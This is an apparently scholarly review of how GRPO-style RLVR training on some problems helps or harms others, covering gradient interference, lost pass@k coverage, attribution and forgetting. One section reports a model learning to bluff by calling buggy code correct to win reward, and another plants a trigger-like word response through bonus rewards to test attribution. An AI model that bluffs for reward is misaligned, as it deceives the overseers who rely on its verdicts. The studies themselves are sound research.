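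The main advantage of measuring the log-probability of a fixed text is that it has no sampling error. Sampling new answers before and after each update would measure the change in success rate directly, but at a success rate of 2%, even 1,000 answers leave a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, which is probably far more than one update changes the rate.

The choice of texts also limits what the probe can detect. A problem that the base model solves half the time supplies two correct answers on average, and one that it solves 1% of the time supplies 0.04. The first problem therefore counts 50 times as much as the second in a pooled average, so even severe interference with hard problems could have little effect on the result.

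The squared change could also grow for another reason. A small shift in a token's score changes its log-probability by a tenth of that shift when the token's probability is 0.9, and by half of it when the probability is 0.5. A drop from 0.9 to 0.5 would therefore make the squared change from the same shift 25 times as large, even if the gradients of different problems had become no more alike. Training makes many base-model texts less likely, so some growth in the squared change is expected.

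Finally, each measurement covers a whole batch, so if an update lowers the log-probability of a correct answer to problem B, any problem in the batch could be responsible, including B itself. Identifying which one would require updating on one problem at a time, starting from the same parameters each time. Nguyen and colleagues show that base-model answers lose probability during training, as they would under interference, but their probe cannot distinguish interference from sharpening on the training problems.

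### What zero-sum advantages cancel

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning should produce little interference. It compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on solutions written by someone else.

The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so subtracting the group's average gradient from every rollout's gradient doesn't change the update. Any component that all the rollouts' gradients share therefore cancels, which is why the sum was zero when all eight inner products were 5. Supervised fine-tuning has no such cancellation, so a gradient direction shared by all solutions stays in the update.

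To turn this into a bound, Zhu, Jin and colleagues assume that the remaining differences within a group have an expected mean squared length of at most V². They also assume that the gradients in supervised training have an expected squared length of at most M². For tasks i and j, the expected inner product of the gradients is then no larger in absolute value than

V_i · V_j under GRPO

M_i · M_j under supervised fine-tuning

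They expect V to be small because all the rollouts in a group come from the same model answering the same prompt. They add that independent random vectors with many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

Their measurements agree with this. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, separately on mathematics, science, logic and programming. On 200 samples per task, the log-probability gradients had a length of about 7.1 in supervised training and about 0.1 in RL, where the differences within a group were about 0.01. The cosine between gradients from different tasks was around 0.1 in supervised training and 0.001 in RL. The cosine between the total parameter changes of two RL runs averaged about 0.00001.

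RL also led to better test scores than supervised training. It raised accuracy on the trained task by an average of 6.8 percentage points and on the other tasks by 2.3, while supervised training lowered scores on the other tasks by an average of 5.1 points. Only one of the twelve cross-task scores for RL fell, which was mathematics after training on programming, from 82.0% to 81.6%.

These results are good evidence that RL on one subject does little harm to average accuracy in another, at least in this model. The theory gives less reason to expect little harm between problems within a subject. V_i · V_j limits the size of the interference, but V_i² limits a problem's gain from its own update in the same way. Making both smaller slows training without changing which problems improve and which get worse.

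The cancelled part also matters less than it seems to. When a model samples from its own distribution, the average of g over all its answers is exactly zero, because the probabilities must always sum to one. Subtracting the group average therefore removes sampling noise from the plain policy gradient, not a systematic conflict. (GRPO often divides by answer length, so the average is then only roughly zero.)

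The argument from random vectors has a similar gap. Differences between rollouts may average to zero, but GRPO weights them by advantage, and the weighted average must be nonzero for the model to learn. The weighted averages for two tasks may point in related directions, depending on what the tasks have in common.

The test scores also suggest that perpendicular updates can still influence other tasks. Mathematics training raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, even though the parameter changes from the mathematics and science runs were almost perpendicular. The influence can also be harmful, as in the case where Ding, Xiong and Yang found almost perpendicular gradients. The cosine between two finished parameter changes compares their overall directions, whereas influence depends on the gradient of the affected task.

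### Measured conflicts between problems

In *GUPO*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew several GRPO batches from one checkpoint, computed one gradient per problem and took the cosine between each pair of gradients within a batch. Of the 563 pairs, 262 (46.5%) had a negative cosine.

Even if the gradients were completely unrelated, about 50% of pairs would conflict. If the 563 pairs were independent coin tosses, the expected number of conflicting pairs would be 281.5, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the observed 262 is slightly fewer than expected. The difference is too small to mean much, especially since each gradient appears in several pairs. The count fits a batch of mostly unrelated problems as well as it fits a mixture of real conflict and real agreement.

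A cosine of −0.3 between the gradients of two problems could come from sampling noise if the noise is concentrated in a few directions in parameter space. Noise spread evenly over a billion parameters would typically produce cosines of only about 0.00003 in size. But suppose one direction makes answers shorter. If the correct rollouts happen to be short for one problem and long for the other, the two gradients could have a large negative cosine, and a new set of rollouts might reverse it. Drawing new rollouts for the same two problems several times would show whether the sign persists.

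Guo and colleagues also applied the update from each batch and measured the change in negative log-likelihood on a fixed validation set. Batches with many negative pairs tended to lower it less, and some raised it. This may be partly because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. For eight gradients of equal length, lowering the average cosine from 0.3 to 0 shortens their mean by 43%, which would reduce the gain from a plain gradient step even if no problem were harmed. Cancellation is a weaker explanation for the updates that raised the negative log-likelihood, but those updates may not have reduced success rates, which can rise while likelihood on fixed texts falls.

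Gradients of answers to the same problem show a clearer pattern. In *BPPO*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 16 answers per prompt from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They divided the similarity for each type of pair by the average for answers to different prompts. Two correct answers to the same prompt had much more similar gradients than answers to different prompts, and so did two wrong answers. For a correct answer paired with a wrong one, the ratio was low and negative. The comparison with different prompts provides the kind of baseline that the count of 262 lacks, but it does not measure how often different problems conflict.

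Barakat and colleagues tested whether hard problems in particular conflict with the rest. For each problem, they computed an agreement score, the inner product of its success-rate gradient with the average gradient over all problems. A negative score means a small step to raise average accuracy would lower success on that problem. The scores cannot all be negative, because their average is the squared length of the average gradient.

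They used problems from MATH, a set of competition-style school problems, and kept only the hardest and easiest for each model. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they compared 86 problems with success rates below 10% and 464 with rates above 85%. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they compared 29 problems below 5% and 627 above 85%. In both models, the scores for hard problems clustered below zero and those for easy problems above it. Since easy problems made up most of each set, they determined most of the average gradient. These scores are the most direct evidence from a language model that improving performance on easy problems can worsen it on hard ones.

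Barakat and colleagues computed gradients only in the final layer, with 4,096 dimensions for the Llama model and 3,584 for the Qwen model. The gradients of two problems can conflict in that layer and agree in the rest of the network. The gradients of the hard problems also depend on very few correct answers, and they left out problems of medium difficulty.

A training experiment by Barakat and colleagues gives some reason to trust such gradients. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct directly for pass@8 and tested it on 500 held-out problems, with 32 answers per problem. At each checkpoint they also measured the cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients. This time the gradients covered all the trained parameters, which were a small set of added weights called LoRA adapters. The figures are averages over five runs.

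| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine of the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Since the pass@8 objective only gives the problems different weights, a negative cosine requires conflict between problems. The conflict also runs both ways. At step 500, a small update to raise pass@1 would have lowered pass@8, which is the harm that concerns researchers in ordinary RLVR. At step 0, such an update would have raised both, though only barely. The conflict grew during training for pass@8, and the experiment does not show whether it would also grow under the usual objective.

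### Problems that resemble no others

Some problems may fail to improve because nothing the model learns from other problems carries over to them. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* studies hard problems, which the model initially solves less than 10% of the time. A hard problem counts as unlearnable if the model wrote at least one correct rollout during training but still solves it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce noise, the researchers kept only problems that met this definition in three separate runs. These made up 30.2% of the hard problems for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 21.9% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 16.7% for Qwen2.5-3B.

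The researchers then sampled 1,000 answers to each of 100 problems per group, averaged the gradients of the correct answers to each problem, and compared these averages between problems. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the gradients of easy problems had cosine similarities above 0.7 with one another. Those of unlearnable problems had low similarity to every group, including their own. Even new problems that GPT-5 wrote with the intention that they require the same strategy often had quite different gradients.

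Noise may account for part of this gap. If a problem has few correct answers, its average gradient is less accurate, which lowers its cosine with other gradients. Suppose the noise in a single rollout's gradient is ten times as long as the signal. Averaging 900 rollouts would preserve about 95% of the true cosine with a noise-free gradient, but averaging 10 would preserve only 30%. Hard problems that the model learned also started below 10%, so comparing problems with equal numbers of correct rollouts would show how much of the gap is not due to noise.

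The other problems apparently failed to help the unlearnable ones but did not harm them. Even if the low similarity is entirely real, it is not negative, and by the influence formula, a problem with a cosine near zero to all the others gets neither help nor harm from them. Training on the unlearnable problems alone suggests the same, since the average reward did not improve meaningfully even with 64 rollouts per problem at each step and no easy problems in the mixture. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter model on correct solutions from a larger one, and the unlearnable problems again proved hard to learn while the others improved.

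The correct rollouts on unlearnable problems may also have taught the model little. When GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning, it gave lower scores to correct answers on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and some reached the right number through serious mistakes. Rewarding such an answer reinforces reasoning that was right only by chance. The study also doesn't examine problems that started above 10% and later declined, since it classes all of those as easy.

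The study's finding of little gradient conflict, mentioned earlier, depends on how one interprets the cosines. At the start of training, the gradients of correct and wrong rollouts were highly similar on all hard problems. During training, they came to oppose each other on the learnable problems and stayed similar on the unlearnable ones. The researchers treat a negative cosine as interference, which is right only if each gradient already includes its advantage. If the gradients are of log-probabilities alone, similarity is harmful, because penalizing the wrong answer also makes the right one less likely.

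### Estimating effects on held-out problems

Data attribution methods trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples. In RLVR, they have mainly been used so far to choose training problems. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues score each training problem by the cosine between its gradient and the average gradient of a set of validation problems. To avoid generating new rollouts, they reuse answers that the starting model generated before training and reweight them for the current model. To save storage, they keep a random subset of each gradient's entries and project that subset onto far fewer dimensions.

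They recompute the scores at the start of each training phase and train on the best-scoring 10% of problems. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on all the problems took up to 2.66 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. After 1,000 steps, the selected problems gave an average accuracy of 70.3% on the two targeted benchmarks, compared with 69.4% for the full set, and 29.6% on four other benchmarks, compared with 27.1%.

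So the scores seem to carry some information about which problems help. They are weaker evidence of harm, because leaving out 90% of the problems could save time even if those problems had no effect. A better test would be to train on the problems with the most negative scores and measure how performance on the validation problems changes. The cosine also ignores the length of the gradient. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues chose this deliberately so that answer length and success rate would not distort the ranking, but it means that a low score cannot show how much damage an update would do.

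*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies influence scores to single rollouts in PPO, the algorithm GRPO was derived from. It uses the scores to filter out rollouts whose reasoning may be unsound even though the final answer earns a reward.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested how far such scores can be trusted by applying several attribution methods to a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT", first with a few supervised examples and then with bonus rewards for some rollouts in the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps. A good method should identify the rollouts that got the bonus.

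The methods' precision was more than four times chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three runs. Within the early training window, no method did much better than chance. When Nautiyal scored individual rollouts and controlled for fluency, the results changed from run to run. For one model, where chance was 50%, a method ranked a rollout with the behaviour above one without it 62% of the time, but only 53% of the time on a new draw of answers from the same model.

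In an earlier, closely matched setup, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining reduced the share of test prompts that produced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points in all three runs. Removing an equal number of other rollouts had no effect. A planted word differs from a mathematical skill, and gradients restricted to the word's own tokens did align with the behaviour in every run. Even so, a single set of gradients from a single run is weak evidence that one mathematics problem harmed another.

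Retraining also measures a somewhat different effect. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that two counterfactuals that coincide in ordinary training differ once a learner shapes its own future data. Problem A could be missing while every later rollout stays the same, or its absence could also change the rollouts the model goes on to write. In the earlier invented example, a one-step influence score could reflect the start of B's decline but not its later failure to recover.

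*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) combined gradient measurements with removal. The model reads a Python function and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and supplies an input on which the function fails. A program checks the input, but the model can earn the reward for "correct" without proof, so it can bluff by calling a buggy function correct. The training set also contains correct functions, for which the same verdict is right.

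Gradients measured before RL showed that an update on either kind of function, correct or buggy, would shift the model's verdicts on the other kind almost as much as on its own. Bottman and Oblomkov inferred that learning to recognise correct functions would at first push the model toward bluffing on buggy ones, unless the reward for finding bugs was high. With a moderate reward and both kinds of function in training, the model called only 26% of held-out buggy functions buggy after ten steps, compared with 92% in a run without correct functions. By step 30 of that second run, however, the model called none of the held-out correct functions correct, down from 80% before RL.

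Only one run left out the correct functions, but it illustrates what convincing evidence requires, which is a predicted direction of harm and a change in outcome when the suspected cause is removed. The task was unusually likely to produce interference because all the problems share the same two possible verdicts, and the right verdict for half of them is wrong for the other half. Mathematics problems seldom conflict so directly.

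## Training records: average accuracy rises while coverage falls

A gradient measurement describes a single point in training, while the record of a whole run shows the combined effect of hundreds of updates. These records are most informative about held-out problems. Because the model does not train on them, any real decline must come from updates made for other problems, though the record seldom shows which updates were responsible.

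### Three models and four tests

Nguyen and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. Each run took 500 steps, with 64 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the base model. The two AIME tests each contain 30 problems from an American school competition. MATH-500 has 500 problems from MATH, and Minerva has 272 undergraduate problems in mathematics, physics and related subjects.

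In the table, coverage means pass@1024 on AIME and pass@256 on the other two tests. Each arrow goes from the base model's score to the GRPO model's score, and the last column gives the change in coverage as a number of problems.

| Model | Test | Pass@1 (%) | Coverage (%) | Change in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 9.73 → 15.16 | 75.86 → 67.77 | −2.4 |
| | AIME 2025 | 4.45 → 8.50 | 67.80 → 64.05 | −1.1 |
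| | MATH-500 | 58.83 → 72.67 | 95.58 → 95.0 | −3 |
| | Minerva | 16.82 → 23.96 | 70.67 → 65.07 | −15 |
| Qwen 7B | AIME 2024 | 16.94 → 27.95 | 81.83 → 84.77 | +0.9 |
| | AIME 2025 | 6.97 → 14.13 | 67.57 → 58.60 | −2.7 |
| | MATH-500 | 59.71 → 80.36 | 96.0 → 92.8 | −16 |
| | Minerva | 11.60 → 29.40 | 66.91 → 60.66 | −17 |
| Llama 3B | AIME 2024 | 3.53 → 11.76 | 53.7 → 49.25 | −1.3 |
| | AIME 2025 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 48.22 → 25.28 | −7 |
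| | MATH-500 | 26.61 → 54.06 | 91.4 → 88.2 | −16 |
| | Minerva | 8.25 → 15.81 | 49.26 → 50.73 | +4 |

Pass@1 rose in all 12 comparisons. Coverage fell in all but two, the 7B model on AIME 2024 and Llama on Minerva. One AIME problem equals 3.3 percentage points, so the 7B model's gain there is less than one problem, and several of the AIME losses are hardly larger. The figures for MATH-500 and Minerva are steadier, and coverage fell in five of those six comparisons, by about 15 problems or more in four of them.

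The largest fall, Llama's on AIME 2025, is also the hardest to interpret. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Llama's base model solved only 0.32% of these problems on a single attempt, and much of its 48% coverage may come from varied guessing. If so, training might have lowered coverage by making the guesses less varied, without removing any sound derivation. Reading the reasoning behind the rare successes, as Yue and colleagues did on GSM8K, would help settle this.

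Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that larger models are affected more. The 7B model lost more coverage than the 1.5B model on three of the four tests. But it gained coverage on AIME 2024, so its average loss over the four was slightly smaller, at 3.9 points compared with 4.5.

### When coverage fell

Coverage began to fall only after accuracy had started to rise. For the 1.5B model, pass@256 averaged over the four tests dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling, while pass@1 continued to rise. Over the same run, the model assigned steadily lower probability to the correct answers in the probe set, which the base model had written before training.

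The length of the run helps to explain that second decline. At 64 problems a step, 500 steps cover 32,000 problems, less than one pass through the training set. If no problem came up twice in a pass, as is usual, each problem was used in at most one update, so nearly all of the fall in the probe answers must have come from updates made for other problems. The fall could still reflect sharpening rather than a lower success rate on the probe problems.

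Chen and colleagues recorded a much longer run, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 passes. The figures below are averages of the results on Minerva and OlympiadBench, which has 675 olympiad-level problems.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Over the first five epochs (passes through the training set), accuracy rose by almost 11 points and coverage fell by 4.5. Over the next fifteen, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points and coverage fell by another 4.6. The success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1% during those fifteen epochs, so the model was still learning, but little of what it learned helped on new problems. Over the whole run, the share of training problems with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight grew from 16.0% to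 64.3%.

The final coverage in this record matches the scores of the REINFORCE model, which was trained with a simpler algorithm than GRPO. This version of REINFORCE compares each reward with a running average rather than with the other rollouts for the same problem, so it can keep updating on a problem after all eight rollouts are correct. GRPO stops updating on the problem at that point, so it might lose less coverage late in training. The GRPO model still finished below the base model, with pass@256 falling from 96.2% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and by two problems on AIME 2025.

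Twenty passes through a small training set also risk overfitting, which could itself reduce coverage. But coverage can evidently fall without repetition, since Nguyen and colleagues' models lost coverage in less than one pass.

### Checks on the scores

For the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Nguyen and colleagues report a pass@256 of 66.9% on Minerva, while Chen and colleagues report 80.9%. This gap is more than twice the loss that Nguyen and colleagues found after training. Chen and colleagues accept an answer if any boxed expression in it is correct, and they allow 4,096 tokens instead of 3,072. They report that the lenient rule raises base-model scores on every test. Some of the accuracy gained in training may therefore come from presenting the final answer better. But strict marking does not explain the fall in coverage, because under the lenient rule their REINFORCE model still dropped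 from 80.9% to 72.4% on Minerva.

Length limits are another possible source of error. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from, all of which reason at length before answering. Under limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from whether the model finished within the limit. Yang recommends comparing models at or above the limit used in training, as both studies do. A tight limit could still bias the comparison in either direction, since RL shortens some models' answers and lengthens others'.

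The Qwen models' MATH-500 scores raise a separate doubt, because a rise in them is weak evidence that a model learned something from its training problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training the Qwen model on random rewards also raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers dispute why random rewards helped. Llama's MATH-500 scores are easier to trust, and they show the same rise in accuracy and fall in coverage.

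Neither study reports repeated runs, but Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times on Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level collection. On held-out problems, average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1% and pass@64 from 57.8% to 60.8%. Only pass@256 fell, from 69.1% to 68.3%. All three runs ended below the base model at pass@256, one by only 0.2 points. On MATH-500, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2%. The gain in accuracy therefore repeats reliably, while the loss of coverage depends on the test and on k, and can be very small.

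The evidence from larger models is mixed, and it shows that RLVR does not always reduce coverage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised pass@1 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. These scores correspond to 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the loss may be a single problem. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that coverage rose for a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. After RL, the model scored higher than its starting version at every k, and at k = 256 it solved 96.3% of the test problems, up from 85.7%. The starting version had already had supervised training on the task, so RL may play a different role there than it does in mathematics.

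### Interference and coverage between checkpoints

To connect the lost coverage with interference, Nguyen and colleagues sampled pairs of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in a run. For each pair, they took correct answers that the earlier checkpoint gave to the test problems and measured how much less probable those answers were under the later checkpoint. This change in probability correlated strongly with the change in pass@128 on all four benchmarks, and they conclude that interference is a key factor in the loss of coverage.

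This correlation is partly arithmetic. When a problem's success rate falls, the average log-probability of its earlier correct answers also falls, by the identity for the probe measure. Pass@128 falls too, so the two quantities fall together whatever caused the drop in success rate.

Training time could explain much of the rest of the relationship. If answer probabilities and coverage both drift downward during training, both will fall a lot between distant checkpoints, even if the declines have separate causes. The points on the graph are also far from independent, because the pairs overlap: ten checkpoints form 45 pairs but cover only nine separate stretches of training. Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints would remove most of the shared trend.

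The correlation has some value as a warning sign. Most correct answers come from problems the model solves often, whereas changes in pass@128 come mainly from problems it seldom solves. Because the two measures move together, the change in the model is probably broad and not confined to a few hard problems. The correlation cannot show what caused that change, because nobody removed the suspected interference to see whether coverage recovered.

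### Problems with improbable correct answers

Nguyen and colleagues then ranked the test problems by change in accuracy and compared those with the largest gains to those with the largest losses. They took 64 of each from MATH-500, 64 of each from Minerva, and three of each from each AIME test. For each group, they measured the perplexity of correct answers written by the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that the model assigns high probability to the text.

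The perplexity measurements fit the winner-take-all account. Correct answers started with low perplexity on the problems that improved and higher perplexity on those that declined, where they became even less likely during training. The answers that the model wrote shifted toward text to which the base model already assigned high probability.

Regression to the mean could account for part of the result, because the researchers chose the problems by their measured change. If the model happens to do well on a problem before training, it will tend to score lower afterwards even if its true success rate has not changed. If 500 problems all had a true success rate of 20% before and after training, and each measurement used 16 answers, the 64 largest apparent declines would average about 23 percentage points. A problem that the model always solves cannot show a decline by chance, so the declining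 group would contain few problems that the model solves very reliably, and this alone could make the group's average perplexity higher.

Yang's study shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved in eight attempts, Yang confirmed just 3.5% after resampling them or reading the answers.

Zhou avoided this difficulty by using one set of answers to classify 3,000 held-out problems and another to measure the change. On what Zhou calls "boundary" problems, those with a base success rate between about 0.2% and 10%, pass@256 fell by 39 points on average over the three GRPO runs. Regression to the mean can't produce this fall because the measurements are separate from the labels. However, the published counts are difficult to reconcile, since one table lists an average of 654 lost problems in the boundary group and another lists 201 for all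 groups together. Zhou's result supports the link between low initial success and later decline, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Selection affects only the claim about which problems declined. The benchmark totals in the first table include every problem, so selection does not change them.

### How training could have cost the Qwen models Minerva problems

The clearest way that training on some problems leads to losses on held-out problems involves the model's choice of method. The Qwen2.5-Math models either reason in ordinary language or write a Python program as part of the answer. To track this choice, Nguyen and colleagues counted any answer containing the word "python" as code reasoning.

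Language reasoning was initially more accurate than code on the training problems, so it earned more rewards and the model used it more and more, until code had almost disappeared from its answers. The model also switched to language on the test problems. This should have helped on AIME and MATH-500, where language had also been more accurate at the start, but code had been more accurate on Minerva. The model gave up code because of rewards it earned on other problems, and its coverage of Minerva fell.

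*Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports the first part of this account. In Qwen2.5-7B, rewards for correct answers also reduced the use of code on logic puzzles, but random rewards and rewards for correct formatting had no significant effect on it. The switch therefore seems to depend on which method earns the reward rather than on RL itself.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a simple model of why such a switch can be harmful. A learner chooses among several strategies and uses the same mix for every problem. Training multiplies each strategy's share of the mix by exp(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate over the training problems and τ is the amount of training, and then rescales the shares to sum to one. A strategy with even a slightly higher f can therefore take over nearly the whole mix as training continues.

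For example, suppose half of the answers use code before training and 1% do afterward, and that one problem can be solved only with code, which works 4% of the time. Training then lowers the success rate on that problem from 2% to 0.04% and its pass@256 from 99.4% to about 10%.

Liu also proves that if every problem had its own mix and training followed the exact gradient, no success rate would fall. In this model, coverage can therefore fall only if problems share strategies. Real language models fall somewhere between fully shared and fully separate mixes, since they can learn to use code for one kind of problem and language for another. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this by letting the initial share of code differ between problems.

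Average accuracy (pass@1) on Minerva rose for both Qwen models, which limits how much the switch away from code can explain. Some problems must have become harder to solve even as the model improved on others, but it has not been shown that these were the problems the base model could solve only with code. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 144 answers per problem to compare the two methods, which should be enough for a first check. Another check would be to prompt the trained model to write Python. If the switch caused the losses, the model should then solve at least some of the lost problems again.

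The 1.5B model also lost coverage on AIME, where language worked better than code on average. A few of those problems may have been solvable only with code too, but the loss could equally have another cause.

Llama offers a rough comparison, because *Mirage or Method?* found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never wrote code on two kinds of logic puzzle. If the smaller Llama model behaves similarly, training could not have made it write much less code, which would fit its slight gain on Minerva. But it lost coverage on the other three tests, so writing less code cannot be the only cause of such losses.

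### Why clipping did not protect other problems

GRPO includes a mechanism called clipping that is meant to keep each update small. For every token in a rollout, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the model being updated and its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. With advantage A, the token contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

to the objective, where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Nguyen and colleagues set ε to 0.2. If a token in a correct rollout starts with a probability of 0.50, it stops contributing to the gradient once its probability exceeds 0.60.

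The version of the formula in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows explicitly that the sum covers only the tokens of sampled rollouts. Because the limit applies only to the batch but the parameters are shared, an update can change the probabilities of answers to other problems by any amount without triggering the limit. Nguyen and colleagues observed that violations of the permitted ratio range stayed at a stable level on the training batch but grew steadily on the probe set.

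Their settings suggest that clipping did little even within the batch. The rollout batch and the mini-batch both contained 64 problems, which normally means one update per batch. When the algorithm computes that update, the two models in the ratio are still identical, so every ρ equals 1 and there is nothing to clip. The stable ratios on the training batch therefore more likely reflect the small learning rate. Clipping matters more when each batch is used for several updates, but it would still not constrain changes on problems outside the batch. It may even narrow the model's range of answers, since Chen, Li and colleagues found that clipping made models more deterministic under random rewards.

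Nguyen and colleagues argue that the usual penalty for drifting from the base model would not help much either. The penalty, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is averaged over answers from the current model, so an answer the model no longer writes has almost no weight in it. If the base model gives the correct answer 2% of the time, dropping that answer and sharing its probability proportionally among the others adds only −ln(0.98), or about 0.02, to the divergence. They trained without the penalty, so this part of their argument is theoretical.

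## Following single problems through training: which are gained and which are lost

The change in a benchmark score is the share of questions a model gains through training minus the share it loses, so the score does not show how large either was. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, compared 13 released models with their base models question by question. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and some were trained with RL and others with supervised fine-tuning. DeepScaleR-1.5B, which was trained with RL, scored 53.5% on OlympiadBench, up from its base model's 48.3%. It gained 11.6% of the questions and lost 6.4%. Averaged over three tests, the share of questions lost ranged from 6.1% to 16.0% across the 13 models.

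Some of these losses are only apparent, because a model that solves a problem half the time will often get it right at one check and wrong at the next without having changed.

### Right at one checkpoint, wrong at the last

Li and colleagues also trained three Qwen2.5 models themselves on 4,000 problems from DeepScaleR, once with GRPO and once with supervised fine-tuning. They saved eight checkpoints in each run and scored one answer per question at each. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Two scores summarise the results:

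- The Ever Correct Score is the share of questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly.
- The Temporal Forgetting Score is the share that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the final one got wrong. It equals the Ever Correct Score minus the final accuracy.

The table gives the Temporal Forgetting Scores in percent. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

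| Model | Training | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 17.3 | 17.4 | 45.5 |
| | Supervised | 15.0 | 29.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 19.0 | 15.8 | 40.9 |
| | Supervised | 15.7 | 16.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 16.3 | 6.4 | 38.9 |
| | Supervised | 19.0 | 14.2 | 49.0 |

The scores range from 6.4% to 56.1% of all questions, although the abstract describes them as shares of the final errors. They are somewhat higher on average for supervised training, so such flips are not unique to RL.

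Chance could produce scores of this size. Suppose the success rate p on a question never changes and each of the eight checks is an independent draw. The probability that the last answer is wrong and at least one of the first seven is right is

(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − p)^7)

A question with a 50% success rate would count as forgotten 49.6% of the time even if the model had forgotten nothing. The figure is 47% for a success rate of 10%, 65% for 25% and 10% for 90%. About 65% of GPQA-Diamond questions would therefore count as forgotten for a model that guessed blindly among the four options, a higher share than for any model in the table.

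Success rates that differ between questions but stay constant during training can also reproduce the OlympiadBench result for Qwen2.5-7B under GRPO. If the model always solved 30% of the questions, never solved 40%, and solved the remaining 30% one time in three, its final accuracy would be 40% and its Temporal Forgetting Score about 19%, close to the observed 39.7% and 19.0%.

Greedy decoding removes sampling randomness within a checkpoint, so the true chance rate is probably lower than the formula gives. But a tiny change in the parameters can still change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen early in an answer, and with it everything that follows. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) later added TheoremQA, a set of 800 science questions without answer options, and found scores of 21.9% and 20.4% for two GRPO models. Guessing among options therefore can't be the whole explanation, but these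 results don't rule out near-ties.

Repeated sampling gives better evidence that success rates changed. For the GRPO run of Qwen2.5-7B, Li and colleagues compared 64 answers from the final checkpoint with 64 answers spread evenly over all eight checkpoints. The spread-out answers solved over 19 percentage points more of AIME 2024, or about six problems out of 30, and 4 points more of AIME 2025. If success rates had stayed the same across checkpoints, the two methods would have done equally well on average, so at least a few problems must have been easier for an earlier checkpoint than for the last one.

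### Problems the model solved every time

Under GRPO, a training problem whose rollouts are all correct produces no update of its own, so if the model later gets worse at it, updates from other problems are the likely cause. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, studied such "mastered" problems in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which they trained on problems that combine images and text.

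By the end of a 450-step GRPO run, the model was failing about 190 of the roughly 500 validation problems it had solved at some point. The number of these apparent losses kept rising after accuracy levelled off at around step 100. However, the set of problems solved at least once can only grow. When accuracy is flat, any growth in that set increases the number of apparent losses, even if the model's chance of solving each problem stays the same.

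Qin and colleagues also report that when they brought mastered problems back during training, 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) contained both right and wrong rollouts. This too could happen without any decline, since a problem with a steady success rate of 97% would have at least one wrong rollout in about 22% of groups of eight.

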